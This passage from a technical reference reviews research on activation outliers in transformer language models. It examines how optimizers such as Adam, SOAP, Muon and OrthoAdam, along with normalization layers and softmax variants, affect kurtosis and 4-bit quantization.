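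SOAP also found better solutions than AdamW in all three designs, so its activations might differ because the model fits the data better, not because of the rotated basis. But better perplexity does not generally come with fewer outliers. Raising AdamW's learning rate, for example, improved the standard design's perplexity but increased its kurtosis.

### How rotation affects training speed

Zhang and colleagues asked a different question, whether Adam learns as fast in rotated axes. They didn't measure outliers. Their main language experiment trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with AdamW and compared random rotations that mixed different sets of weights:

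| Rotation | Weights mixed together | Effect on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | those leading into the same neuron | none, or slightly better |
| Input-wise | those coming from the same neuron | slower |
| Layer-wise | all those in one weight matrix | slower still |
| Global | all those in the network | 16% slower |

A vision transformer with 22 million parameters showed the same pattern, but the global rotation slowed it by 96%. ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention, hardly slowed. In a control run using SGD, the loss curve of a globally rotated GPT-2 matched the unrotated one, as equivariance requires. So neither the rotation itself nor its rounding errors caused the slowdown under Adam. Retuning β₂ didn't help the rotated model.

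Rotations can also speed Adam up. Zhang and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ of each layer's gradient every 250 steps and ran Adam on the rotated gradient UᵀGV. GPT-2 trained faster this way than with ordinary Adam. The method resembles SOAP and, in a simplified form, Muon. Just after each decomposition, UᵀGV is the diagonal matrix S. Without running averages, Adam divides each nonzero entry by its size, which turns S into the identity. Rotating back then gives UVᵀ, which is Muon's update.

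Zhang and colleagues also looked for a property of the axes that would predict these results. A bound on the largest gradient entry improved under global rotation, although training got worse. A measure based on the second derivatives of the loss matched the results for the global and singular-value rotations but not for the output-wise one. The best predictor was how close the singular values of each layer's update were to being equal. They were most equal with the singular-value rotation and least equal with the global one. This is a correlation, and Zhang and colleagues offer no theory of why some axes give more equal singular values.

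### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The rotations mix different weights, which explains most of the apparent conflict between the 16% slowdown and both Anthropic's finding that rotated models train as well as the baseline and OrthoAdam's matched perplexities.

Singh distinguishes rotations that leave the loss unchanged from rotations of parameter space in general. Anthropic's shared rotation leaves the loss unchanged. As shown earlier, in exact arithmetic, training with it is equivalent to a baseline run, so it can't slow Adam down. Zhang and colleagues' global rotation can change the loss because it mixes weights from unrelated layers.

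Anthropic's independent rotations lie in between. Each rotates only the residual-stream side of one matrix. For a matrix that reads from the stream, this mixes weights leading into the same neuron, which is the output-wise rotation that did not harm GPT-2. For a matrix that writes to the stream, it mixes weights coming from the same neuron, which is the input-wise rotation, the mildest of the three that slowed training.

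The embedding layer may account for part of the input-wise slowdown. When Zhang and colleagues rotated one type of layer at a time, training slowed most when they mixed the embedding weights of different tokens. Mixing only weights within each token's embedding caused no noticeable slowdown. They suspect word frequency is the reason, because a rare token's weights seldom receive a gradient and so need a larger multiplier than a common token's, and mixing the two forces them to share one. Anthropic's rotations did not mix the weights of different tokens.

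OrthoAdam mixes all the weights of a tensor, much like the layer-wise rotation, so it should have slowed training a little. A modest slowdown barely changes the final loss, so it may have gone unnoticed. With Adam, Kaul and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 26.6 after 40,000 steps and 22.7 after 320,000. If the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, a model that needs 16% more steps would have reached about 26.9 after 40,000. OrthoAdam reached 26.8, which corresponds to a slowdown of about 10%, although a gap that small could also be chance. Anthropic also compared final losses, and its rotated models differed slightly from the baseline early in training.

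The speed results also suggest that Adam can keep its speed advantage without favoring single residual-stream coordinates. Much of that advantage seems to come from giving different tokens and neurons their own step sizes, and rotating the residual-stream side of the embedding and reading matrices preserves these. The value matrices in the attention layers are an exception, because rotating them noticeably slowed GPT-2's training even when the rotation was only output-wise.

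## Experiments on normalization layers

Researchers suspected that the per-channel scales in normalization layers caused outliers years before they suspected Adam. OrthoAdam removed outliers only from models without these scales, so the optimizer can't have been the only cause of the outliers in those experiments.

### Per-channel scales as an amplifier

The effect of a per-channel scale depends on where the normalization layer sits. BERT and other early transformers use post-norm, and most current language models use pre-norm:

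post-norm: x → Norm(x + layer(x))

pre-norm: x → x + layer(Norm(x))

In a post-norm model, the residual stream is the output of a normalization layer, so a large entry in γ directly produces a large coordinate in the stream. In a pre-norm model, γ multiplies only the copy of the vector that a layer reads and leaves the stream itself unscaled.

Kovaleva and colleagues, who mostly studied post-norm models, attributed outliers to the learned scales and offsets. To watch the outliers form, they trained BERT-medium, which has 512 coordinates, from scratch. After about 50,000 steps, some scales and offsets began to move away from their starting values, at roughly the time the loss began to fall. They left open whether the two changes were causally related. By the end of training, coordinate 417 had an extreme scale and offset, and its activations were also large.

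Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, made a stronger claim, that γ amplifies outliers. In a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, they found that γ and the LayerNorm output had extreme values in the same coordinates, including 308. They then took γ out of the LayerNorm, leaving

(x − μ)/σ + β/γ

and multiplied by γ later, in the next weight matrix and in the path that bypasses it. The network computes the same function, but the tensor that has to be quantized is milder. At 6 bits, the cosine similarity between the quantized and original values had ranged from 93.3% to 98.6% across the model's 12 post-attention LayerNorms. Without γ it ranged from 98.7% to 99.4%, and the weights that absorbed γ quantized almost as well as before.

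This shows that γ enlarges the outliers in a trained BERT, but a model trained without γ might still have some. The tensor without γ still had outliers. Kovaleva et al. also found sensitive coordinates in GPT-2, a pre-norm model in which an ordinary weight matrix writes each layer's output to the residual stream. Zeroing the weights and biases that write to six of the stream's coordinates multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

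Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outlier channels first appeared in the first normalization layer's output in every model examined, and attributes them to the learned rescaling. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training in a 4-bit format, found learned normalization scales of up to about 100 in models with softmax attention and about 2 in models with linear attention, which has no softmax.

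Qiu and colleagues, however, trained a model in which nearly all the scales stayed close to 1, except in the outlier coordinate, 304, where they fell as low as 0.004. *DINOv3* (2025), on a large image model, similarly reports that the final LayerNorm learned to shrink the outlier coordinates substantially. Scales like these reduce a large value already in the residual stream before it reaches the next layer, so they can't be amplifying the outliers.

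### Outliers without learned scales

A more direct test is to train models without the learned scales. He et al. trained 130-million-parameter transformers on code with AdamW, using LayerNorm, RMSNorm or scale-free RMSNorm, and measured neuron-RMS kurtosis in the residual stream at the input to the second of six blocks. Outliers appeared with all three types of layer, and in both pre-norm and post-norm models. The pre-norm model with scale-free RMSNorm had the highest kurtosis, even though its normalization layers had no learnable parameters.

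He and colleagues describe kurtosis as increasing by more than four orders of magnitude during training. This can only refer to the amount by which kurtosis exceeds its minimum of 1, because kurtosis itself cannot exceed 768 at a width of 768.

Anthropic's earlier test with a single shared scale had also left the outliers in place, but Kaul and colleagues found that a single scale moderately reduced them. In their GPT-2 models trained with Adam and softmax-1, replacing per-channel RMSNorm with single-scale RMSNorm lowered kurtosis from 230 to 140, the 40% reduction mentioned earlier. Kurtosis was 245 with LayerNorm, close to the 230 with per-channel RMSNorm, so subtracting the mean made little difference.

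These studies differ in their data, their attention layers and their measures of kurtosis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In all of them, though, outliers form under Adam even without per-channel scales. The other operation in a normalization layer, dividing by the size of the vector, remains a possible cause.

### The Outlier Protected block

Removing normalization altogether usually makes transformers train slowly or fail, which would make a comparison of outliers unfair. He et al. therefore designed a replacement, the Outlier Protected block, that trains about as well as a standard pre-norm block. It has no normalization layer between the stream and the layers that read from it:

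y = x + β₁ · attention(x)

x_next = y + β₂ · feedforward(αy)

The small multipliers β₁ and β₂ replace one function of normalization. In a pre-norm model, the stream grows with depth while the size of each layer's input stays fixed, so later layers change the stream by a shrinking proportion. Without normalization, the layers' outputs can compound instead. Setting β to roughly 1/√depth prevents this, because the sum of the scaled outputs, if they are independent, is then about as large as a single unscaled output. The optional factor α keeps the inputs to the feed-forward layer's nonlinearity at a typical size of about 1. He and colleagues also multiplied the initial embeddings by 50 so that the stream starts at about this size.

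The block also has to control the attention scores. If one score is far above the others, softmax gives almost all the weight to that token. The entropy of the attention weights, −Σ a log a, then falls towards zero, and training can become unstable. Normalizing the attention layer's input usually limits this. He et al. mostly used QK-Norm instead, which normalizes each head's query and key vectors just before their dot product. In a head of width 64, both vectors have length 8 if the learned scales are 1. Their dot product lies between −64 and 64, so after the usual division by √64, every score lies between −8 and 8.

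QK-Norm clearly improved training at 320 million parameters. The standard block and the Outlier Protected block both reached a perplexity of 16.2 on a collection of books. Without QK-Norm, the unnormalized model reached 16.6 at the same learning rate, but only with a numerically more stable implementation of attention. At a lower learning rate, where training was stable without that implementation, the model reached 17.4.

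The results held for larger models trained with AdamW:

| Model | Training tokens | Kurtosis, standard block | Kurtosis, Outlier Protected block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 4.2 billion | peak over 1,000 in the worst layer | at most about 20 in any layer |
| 1.2 billion parameters | 90 billion | at least 10 times that of the other block | lower throughout training |
| 7 billion parameters | 6 billion | over 600, averaged over layers | peak under 10 |

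In each case, the two blocks reached about the same loss. The 7-billion-parameter models had been trained on less than one token per parameter, far less than developers normally use, so their result shows only that the block prevents outliers early in training at that size. The evidence about longer training comes from the smaller model.

### Taking the block apart

"Removing normalization" is a misleading summary of this experiment. The block also changes the residual branches and keeps a normalization layer inside each attention head. He and colleagues separated the changes in 130-million-parameter models trained with AdamW. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above, and the values are peak kurtosis at the second block, with the standard deviation over three runs:

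| Change | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm block with RMSNorm | 131.8 ± 21.2 |
| Scale down the residual branches | 46.4 ± 14.0 |
| Add QK-Norm | 12.7 ± 10.2 |
| Remove the normalization before the feed-forward layer | 11.8 ± 8.0 |
| Remove the normalization before queries and keys | 6.4 ± 1.3 |
| Remove the normalization before values | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

The first two changes cut kurtosis tenfold with all the original normalization layers still in place. Removing those layers cut it by another factor of three, though that factor is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. In another variant, without QK-Norm, He and colleagues removed the normalization before the values and the feed-forward layer. Kurtosis was 64.0 ± 49.5, no improvement on the 46.4 of the model that kept those layers.

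*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) provides evidence that QK-Norm is important. In its models with 290 million parameters, adding QK-Norm made a fixed coordinate stand out less, lowering the ratio that measures this from 28.3 to 6.8. But QK-Norm isn't essential for reducing outliers. When He and colleagues trained a version of their block that limits the attention scores with a tanh function instead, its peak kurtosis was still below that of the standard block.

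The clearest evidence that normalization itself contributes to outlier dimensions comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues added a single LayerNorm back to their 1.2-billion-parameter model, just before the output matrix. Compared with the otherwise identical model without it, kurtosis rose in the last few blocks before the new layer and hardly changed in the earlier ones. However, a LayerNorm includes per-channel scales, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scales or the division by the standard deviation caused the increase. A scale-free RMSNorm in the same position would have separated the two effects.

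He and colleagues found the same tendency outside transformers. Normalization raised kurtosis in their fully connected image classifier, whether they trained it with Adam or SGD.

### Normalizing what a layer writes

In a follow-up project, *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) trained models with an 8-bit format for all the matrix products inside the transformer blocks, including those in attention. The Outlier Protected design, which removes almost all normalization, diverged early. The learned scales in its QK-Norm had grown out of control, partly because developers usually exempt such scales from weight decay.

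Freezing these scales kept the model stable until the learning rate began to decay, after about 42 billion tokens, when it diverged too. By then the last layers had large outliers, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that unnormalized outputs had added up in the residual stream. They solved the problem by normalizing each layer's output before adding it to the stream:

x → x + Norm(layer(x))

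With this design, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably on 420 billion tokens. In a shorter comparison, kurtosis in some of its activations was orders of magnitude lower than in a pre-norm model with the same loss. Training used AdamW, and the new normalization layers had per-channel scales. So a model can have both suspected causes of outliers and still have few of them, if it normalizes the outputs of its layers instead of their inputs.

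The position of normalization also affects massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues varied it in 7-billion-parameter models:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before each layer (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Before and after each layer | 9.8 | 520 |
| After each layer, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate (DynamicTanh) | 10.0 | 153 |

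An RMSNorm on a layer's output limits how much the layer can add to the residual stream, which makes it hard for it to write a value in the thousands on its own. An RMSNorm on the input (pre-norm) has a less direct effect. When *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) removed the RMSNorm in front of the feed-forward layer, the massive activations remained throughout the network but changed in size.

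### Why dividing by the length might help outliers grow

According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a coordinate of the residual stream vector in a pre-norm model can become very large with almost no effect on the computation, because the next layer's input depends mainly on the vector's direction.

This is true if the whole vector grows, but less so if only one coordinate does. In the earlier example of 1,279 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 50, RMSNorm divides the vector by 1.72, which leaves the ordinary coordinates at 0.58. If the large coordinate grows to 500, the divisor becomes 14.0 and the ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.07. Later layers would need weights eight times as large to recover the same signal. Growth in one coordinate is therefore harmless only if the rest of the network adjusts to it. However, Qiu and colleagues argue that networks make use of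 this shrinking, a claim discussed in a later section.

He and colleagues looked instead at how similar the vectors of different tokens become. Their explanation rests on the identity given earlier for neuron-RMS kurtosis, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let X be the n × d matrix of activations, with one row per token, scaled so that its entries have a mean square of 1. The entries of XᵀX are dot products between coordinates, and those of XXᵀ are dot products between tokens. The sum of the squared entries of a symmetric matrix M is the trace of M², and moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change its trace. Therefore

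trace(XᵀX XᵀX) = trace(XXᵀ XXᵀ)

and both matrices have the same sum of squared entries. The j-th diagonal entry of XᵀX is n sⱼ², where sⱼ is the root-mean-square size of coordinate j. The squares of these diagonal entries add up to n² Σ sⱼ⁴, which is n²d times the kurtosis. The other entries of XᵀX supply the identity's second term, the squared dot products between different coordinates.

If all tokens have vectors of the same length, dividing by n²d gives a more readable form:

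kurtosis + correlation between coordinates = d × mean squared cosine similarity between tokens

Here "correlation between coordinates" stands for the second term after the division. Since this term can't be negative, the similarity between tokens sets an upper limit on kurtosis. In a model of width 2,048, kurtosis can't exceed about 20 if the mean squared similarity is 0.01, but it can reach 2,048 if all the tokens point in the same direction.

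He and colleagues propose that normalization encourages outliers by making tokens more similar. In their 1.2-billion-parameter model with the standard block, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar tokens. Average token similarity in that layer peaked at over 0.8 and kurtosis at over 1,000, at about the same point in training. Adding the final LayerNorm to the Outlier Protected model raised both similarity and kurtosis in the same few blocks. Scaling down the residual branches of a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model made its tokens less similar and cut peak kurtosis about tenfold, though perplexity rose by 0.2.

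The causation could also run the other way, from outliers to similarity. By the identity, a kurtosis of 1,000 at width 2,048 requires a mean squared similarity of at least 0.49. A coordinate that is large and has the same sign on every token makes all the vectors point in a similar direction, so the two curves would still rise together.

Similarity also does not determine how much of the right-hand side goes into outliers. If every token has the vector (1, 1, …, 1), the tokens are identical and the kurtosis is 1. A rotation can turn this vector into (√d, 0, …, 0), which leaves the tokens identical but raises the kurtosis to d.

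He and colleagues also worked out an intermediate case, in which the coordinates are independent Gaussians and every pair of tokens has correlation ρ. For many tokens and a wide network, the kurtosis is about 1 + 2ρ². Even identical tokens (ρ = 1) reach only 3, so a kurtosis in the hundreds requires something that favors the stored axes. In actual training, the SOAP runs mentioned earlier had more similar tokens than the Adam runs but far fewer outliers.

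### Softmax-1 and the combination experiments

Kaul and colleagues tested whether a rotated optimizer is enough by itself. Besides normalization, they varied the attention function. Their softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

aᵢ = exp(xᵢ)/(1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

The weights no longer have to add up to 1, so they can all be close to zero when no token is relevant. The extra 1 acts like an additional token that always has a score of 0 and contributes nothing to the output.

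Kaul and colleagues tested whether the first token attracts the unused attention weight because every later token can attend to it. When they let the first ten tokens attend to each other freely, the fifth token became the dominant one. In their test model, the first token received 46% of all attention with ordinary softmax and 4% with softmax-1.

The table shows the relevant combinations in their 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, trained for 40,000 steps:

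| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | ordinary | 26.9 | 264 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, per-channel | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single scale | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, per-channel | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188 |
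| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | ordinary | 27.3 | 323 |

Kurtosis falls to 3 only when OrthoAdam is combined with both a modified softmax and normalization without per-channel scales. Restoring either the per-channel scales or ordinary softmax raises kurtosis back into the hundreds, even though OrthoAdam still computes its updates in a different basis from the one the parameters are stored in. This suggests that outliers have several sources, and that removing one leaves the others able to produce them.

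The result for per-channel scales fits the theory, since these scales break the rotation symmetry under any optimizer. It is less clear why per-channel RMSNorm did worse with OrthoAdam than with Adam, or why LayerNorm, which also has per-channel scales, did better than RMSNorm. Kaul and colleagues report one value for each combination of optimizer and normalization layer, so differences of this size might be partly due to chance.

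The softmax result is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores, which don't change when the residual stream is rotated. With single-scale RMSNorm and uniformly random optimizer rotations, no stored axis should be special, whichever softmax the model uses. Something else in the training set-up must have favored the stored axes, perhaps the way the optimizer builds its rotations from smaller pieces, and ordinary softmax must have made the effect visible.

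The 323 also probably reflects massive activations more than outlier dimensions. Kaul and colleagues reported the first token separately in the runs with eight times as many steps. With OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 446 on the first token and 20 on later ones, compared with 515 and 142 for Adam. So OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers from later tokens.

The results differed for a Llama-style model of the same size, whose kurtosis on later tokens was 170 with either optimizer under ordinary softmax. Only combining OrthoAdam with softmax-1 reduced it, to 6.9. The two ordinary-softmax runs agree to within 2% on every outlier measure, which is surprisingly close for models trained with different optimizers, so it would be useful to repeat this comparison.

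### Does the inference hold for SOAP?

He and colleagues used SOAP to train pre-norm models with scale-free RMSNorm and ordinary softmax. These conditions nearly match those of the 323 result, with a different rotated optimizer, yet kurtosis stayed low. The choice of measure can't explain the difference, because their sequences had only 128 tokens, and a massive activation on each first token would have raised neuron-RMS kurtosis sharply. Ordinary softmax therefore doesn't always produce large outliers when the other two sources are absent.

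Per-channel scales aren't always enough to create outliers either. In the OPT-125m experiments described earlier, SOAP brought kurtosis down to 5.1 in a model with LayerNorm and ordinary softmax, even though each of these components alone had kept OrthoAdam from preventing outliers.

He et al. reach almost the opposite conclusion to that of Kaul et al. They attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between pre-norm layers and per-coordinate optimizers, so changing either one should prevent them. Their OPT-125m results mostly support this, since the Outlier Protected block and SOAP each sharply lowered the standard model's kurtosis. But using both lowered it further, so the results support only the weaker claim that either change reduces outliers, because each left some that the other removed.

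The disagreement may come from differences between the two optimizers. SOAP computes its axes from the gradients, while OrthoAdam draws them at random. SOAP also trains per-channel scales with ordinary AdamW, while OrthoAdam rotates their gradients too. Neither study tested whether these differences matter. A better test would combine single-scale RMSNorm with a rotation-equivariant optimizer, such as Muon, and then add back one suspected cause at a time.

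## Outlier-Safe Pre-Training and the joint test of the causes

If outliers have several independent causes, a model should lose them completely only when all the causes are removed at once. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this with a training recipe known as OSP, which includes Muon and single-scale RMSNorm, in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They also trained versions without some of the changes to test how the suspected causes combine. Their model was about ten times the size of those in which Kaul and colleagues compared all their combinations.

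### The three parts of the recipe

OSP changes a standard Llama-style transformer in three places.

Muon trains the weight matrices inside the layers, while Adam continues to train the embedding and output matrices. The embedding and output matrices have a row for every token in the vocabulary, so orthogonalizing them takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues found that doing so cut training throughput by a further 6%. Muon's developers had also reported that models converge better when Adam trains the embeddings.

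Single-scale RMSNorm replaces the usual normalization layers. Park and colleagues write it as γx/‖x‖, where γ is a single learned number. Since RMS(x) = ‖x‖/√d, this is the layer defined at the start of this reference, with α = γ/√d. They first tried a fixed scale instead of a learned one. One value made the activations too small early in training and slowed convergence, and another made training unstable later.

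The third part is a pair of learned d × d matrices, one just after the embedding and one just before the output matrix. They start out orthogonal, so at first they don't change vector lengths. They are meant to keep outliers that Adam creates in the embeddings from entering the residual stream as outliers.

The finished model runs in ordinary inference software because the projections can be multiplied into the embedding and output matrices after training, and a single-scale RMSNorm is an RMSNorm whose d scales are all equal. Gated attention and removing normalization layers both require changes to the software.

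### Why the projection restores the symmetry

Park and colleagues describe the projection as redistributing outliers across dimensions. The rotation argument gives a stronger reason for it. Let e be a token's stored embedding and P the projection, so that the token's residual stream starts at Pe. If R rotates the whole stream, P becomes RP, and the gradient g at the start of the stream becomes Rg. The gradient for the embedding was Pᵀg, and it is now

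(RP)ᵀRg = PᵀRᵀRg = Pᵀg

Adam receives the same gradient as before and takes the same step. The gradient for P changes from geᵀ to Rgeᵀ, so Muon's step for P rotates with the stream. The projection before the output matrix works the same way.

Adam still favors the axes in which the embeddings are stored, but these are no longer the axes of the residual stream. This works only if Muon trains the projection P, because Adam would favor the stream's axes again when updating it. Park and colleagues report using Adam only for the embedding layers, which implies that Muon trained the projections.

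With all three parts in place and random initial weights that favor no direction, rounding is the only thing in the model or its training that depends on the stream's stored axes, so the predicted excess kurtosis is 0.

### The ablation

Park and colleagues trained six models on 100 billion tokens each. The checkpoint list in dmis-lab's *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), the project's code repository, confirms which parts each model had. The middle column below follows from the rotation argument:

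| Model | What still depends on the stream's stored axes | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam throughout | Adam on all weights, per-channel scales | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings | Adam on embeddings, per-channel scales | 1,575.12 |
| The same, with projections | per-channel scales | 703.23 |
| Muon throughout | per-channel scales | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings and single-scale RMSNorm | Adam on embeddings | 66.69 |
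| All three parts | nothing | 0.04 |

The model trained with the complete recipe came within 0.04 of the predicted value, and its kurtosis stayed near zero throughout training. Every model that kept an axis-dependent part developed outliers.

According to the model card for dmis-lab's *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (OSP), the model was trained in bfloat16, so rounding in this format didn't produce heavy tails by itself over 100 billion tokens. The model also kept ordinary softmax. In the GPT-2 experiments by Kaul and colleagues, kurtosis rose back to 323 with ordinary softmax, despite OrthoAdam and single-scale RMSNorm, and the rotation argument couldn't explain why. The OSP result suggests that some other feature of the GPT-2 training set-up was responsible.

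The intermediate values are less reliable. Park and colleagues report only one value per configuration, and the values for the two models in which only the per-channel scales break the symmetry differ by a factor of two. It is also unclear from their definition whether they average kurtosis over tokens or compute it once on the pooled values from all tokens. If they pool the values, a few massive activations can dominate the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens with one massive activation of 2,000, the average per-token kurtosis was 4.3, but the pooled kurtosis would be about 735,000. Some of the reported kurtosis of 1,819 may therefore come from massive activations instead of outlier dimensions.

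### Which optimizer trained the normalization scales?

The "Muon throughout" model shows that outliers can form without a per-coordinate optimizer only if no such optimizer trained its per-channel scales. Muon is designed for matrices, but the scales of a normalization layer form a vector. Park and colleagues used the JAX framework, and the version of Muon in Optax, a JAX optimizer library, trains such parameters with Adam. If they did the same, the model still had a per-coordinate optimizer on the scales, each of which multiplies a single coordinate.

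They probably did not. Park and colleagues say they use Adam "exclusively" for the embedding layers. In dmis-lab's published code, Muon stacks matrices of the same shape to orthogonalize them together, and passes all other gradients through the same function one at a time. A comment describes these as "normalized individually".

If the function treats a vector m as a one-column matrix, the only singular value is the length ‖m‖, and orthogonalizing m gives m/‖m‖. This divides every coordinate by the same number, so it isn't per-coordinate scaling. The published code doesn't show which parameters the training script passed to this function, so some doubt remains.

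On this reading, the model reached an excess kurtosis of 361 without Adam or a similar optimizer. This is possible because γ contains one number for each stored axis, and even SGD updates these numbers separately. The size of the effect varies, however. In He and colleagues' SOAP experiment with LayerNorm, neuron-RMS kurtosis was only 5.1, even though AdamW trained the per-channel scales.

### Is Adam alone to blame?

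The ablation contradicts the claim that Adam alone causes outliers. Replacing Adam with Muon for the weight matrices inside the layers, which hold most of the parameters, reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. Replacing the per-channel scales as well brought the total reduction to 96%.

The ablation also doesn't establish that normalization is the main cause and Adam a minor one, because no model in it combines Adam with single-scale RMSNorm. Anthropic's researchers and Kaul and colleagues each trained smaller models with that combination and found that heavy tails remained. Changing only the normalization layer would therefore probably not have removed them here either.

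The results fit better with the view that any component that treats the stored axes differently from other directions can produce outliers, and that Adam is one such component. This also explains why we can't attribute a fixed share of the effect to each cause. Single-scale RMSNorm cut excess kurtosis by a factor of 24 in the model without projections, but by a factor of more than 17,000 in the model with them, because in that model it removed the last remaining cause.

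It would also be useful to train a model with Muon for all parameters, single-scale RMSNorm and no projections. If the rotation argument is right, this model should also have an excess kurtosis of 0. That result would show that the projections are needed only because Adam trains the embeddings. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) likewise notes that the effects of the optimizer and the architecture changes in OSP have to be separated.

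He and colleagues found that, under AdamW, RMSNorm without learned scales gave the highest kurtosis of the layers they compared, and only a rotated optimizer such as SOAP kept it low. Park and colleagues also cite them for nearly the opposite claim, that this layer prevents outliers. The mistake doesn't affect OSP, which changes the optimizer too.

The learning rates further complicate the comparison. Park and colleagues used 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon, but the difference in step size may be much greater than tenfold. Muon's step has singular values close to its learning rate η, so in a square matrix of width 2,048, a typical entry changes by about η/√2048, or η/45. Adam can change every entry by about its own learning rate. Adam's entries therefore moved up to about 450 times as far per step, unless the code rescales Muon's steps to compensate, as some versions do.

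Higher learning rates increased outliers in most of the earlier experiments, and *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found the same tendency across several optimizers. The Adam model's kurtosis of 1,819 may be higher than it would be at a lower learning rate. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) instead matches the root-mean-square size of the updates when comparing optimizers. The comparisons among the five Muon models don't have this learning-rate problem.

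### What the ablation models lose at 4 bits

Park and colleagues quantized all six models by simple rounding and measured their perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. In the "all 4 bits" columns, the weights, the activations, and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens have 4 bits each. The last column adds a Hadamard transform, a fixed rotation that the model applies inside its feed-forward layers while it runs.

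| Model | 16 bits | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | All 4 bits | All 4 bits, with Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam throughout | 11.4 | 21.6 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings | 11.4 | 13.8 | 10,000 | 15.8 |
| The same, with projections | 12.3 | 14.8 | 115 | 22.3 |
| Muon throughout | 11.7 | 14.8 | 800,000 | 24.8 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings and single-scale RMSNorm | 11.2 | 12.4 | 44.2 | 34.1 |
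| All three parts | 11.2 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 13.5 |

The complete recipe does best in every column, and at this stage of training it doesn't reduce full-precision quality. But kurtosis poorly predicts how the other models rank. Switching the weight matrices to Muon barely changed kurtosis, yet it cut perplexity with 8-bit activations from 21.6 to 13.8. Muon may also make the weights easier to round.

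The "Muon throughout" model has a fifth of the Adam model's kurtosis but ten times its 4-bit perplexity. The Hadamard transform lowers that perplexity to 24.8, so most of the damage must come from values inside the feed-forward layers. The rotation argument doesn't apply there, because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which makes these axes special under any optimizer. This is probably also why the Hadamard transform still helps the complete recipe, whose residual stream has no outliers to remove.

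### One trillion tokens

Park and colleagues then trained the complete recipe and an Adam baseline on one trillion tokens each, or about 250,000 steps. The OSP model's kurtosis stayed low for the whole run. These are the average scores on ten benchmarks:

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 45.9 | 26.5 |
| OSP | 44.4 | 35.7 |

Eight of the ten benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model that guessed on these and got nothing right on the other two would average about 25. The Adam model therefore kept about 6% of its margin over guessing after quantization, while the OSP model kept a little over half. Twelve open models of similar size, from families such as Llama, Qwen and OLMo, scored between 26.2 and 29.3 at 4 bits.

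The quantized OSP model is still much worse than the original. Its score fell from 10.5 to 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 22.4 to 7.8 on the trivia benchmark.

With longer training, the OSP model also fell behind the Adam model at 16-bit precision. After 100 billion tokens, their averages were 41.4 and 41.5 respectively, but after one trillion tokens the Adam model led by 1.5 points and was ahead on nine of the ten benchmarks. The cause could be the OSP recipe itself or a poorly chosen learning rate. *Survey of Optimizers* argues that a slightly worse model may be preferable if it is much easier to quantize. That depends on whether developers intend to run the model at 4 bits, and on how well they could repair an ordinary model instead.

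All the OSP models have 1.4 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the 1.5-point gap grows or shrinks with model size. Park and colleagues planned to test models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### How much advantage remains after repair

Methods for repairing trained models remove most of OSP's advantage. Park and colleagues applied several of them at 4 bits and measured perplexity:

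| Method | Adam | OSP |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| With a Hadamard transform in the feed-forward layers | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| With the transform and GPTQ | 3,723.46 | 14.29 |
| QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

GPTQ rounds each weight in a way that limits the error in a layer's output. QuaRot also rotates the residual stream, as described at the start of this reference. SpinQuant learns its rotations instead of using fixed ones.

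After SpinQuant, the Adam model's perplexity is only 9% higher than OSP's, so OSP offers a modest improvement to developers who already use SpinQuant. It can also simplify quantization, because the OSP model with GPTQ and one Hadamard transform has lower perplexity than the Adam model with SpinQuant. Park and colleagues report only perplexity for these methods at this scale. The Adam model starts 1.5 points ahead on the benchmarks, so it is unclear whether OSP would still lead on them after SpinQuant.

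QuaRot's results provide another check on the theory. Rotating the residual stream lowered the Adam model's perplexity from 3,723 to 16.6 but barely changed the OSP model's, which went from 14.29 to 14.38. If training favors no axes, a random rotation should leave the model just as easy or hard to quantize. SpinQuant can still help because it searches for rotations that reduce the quantization error.

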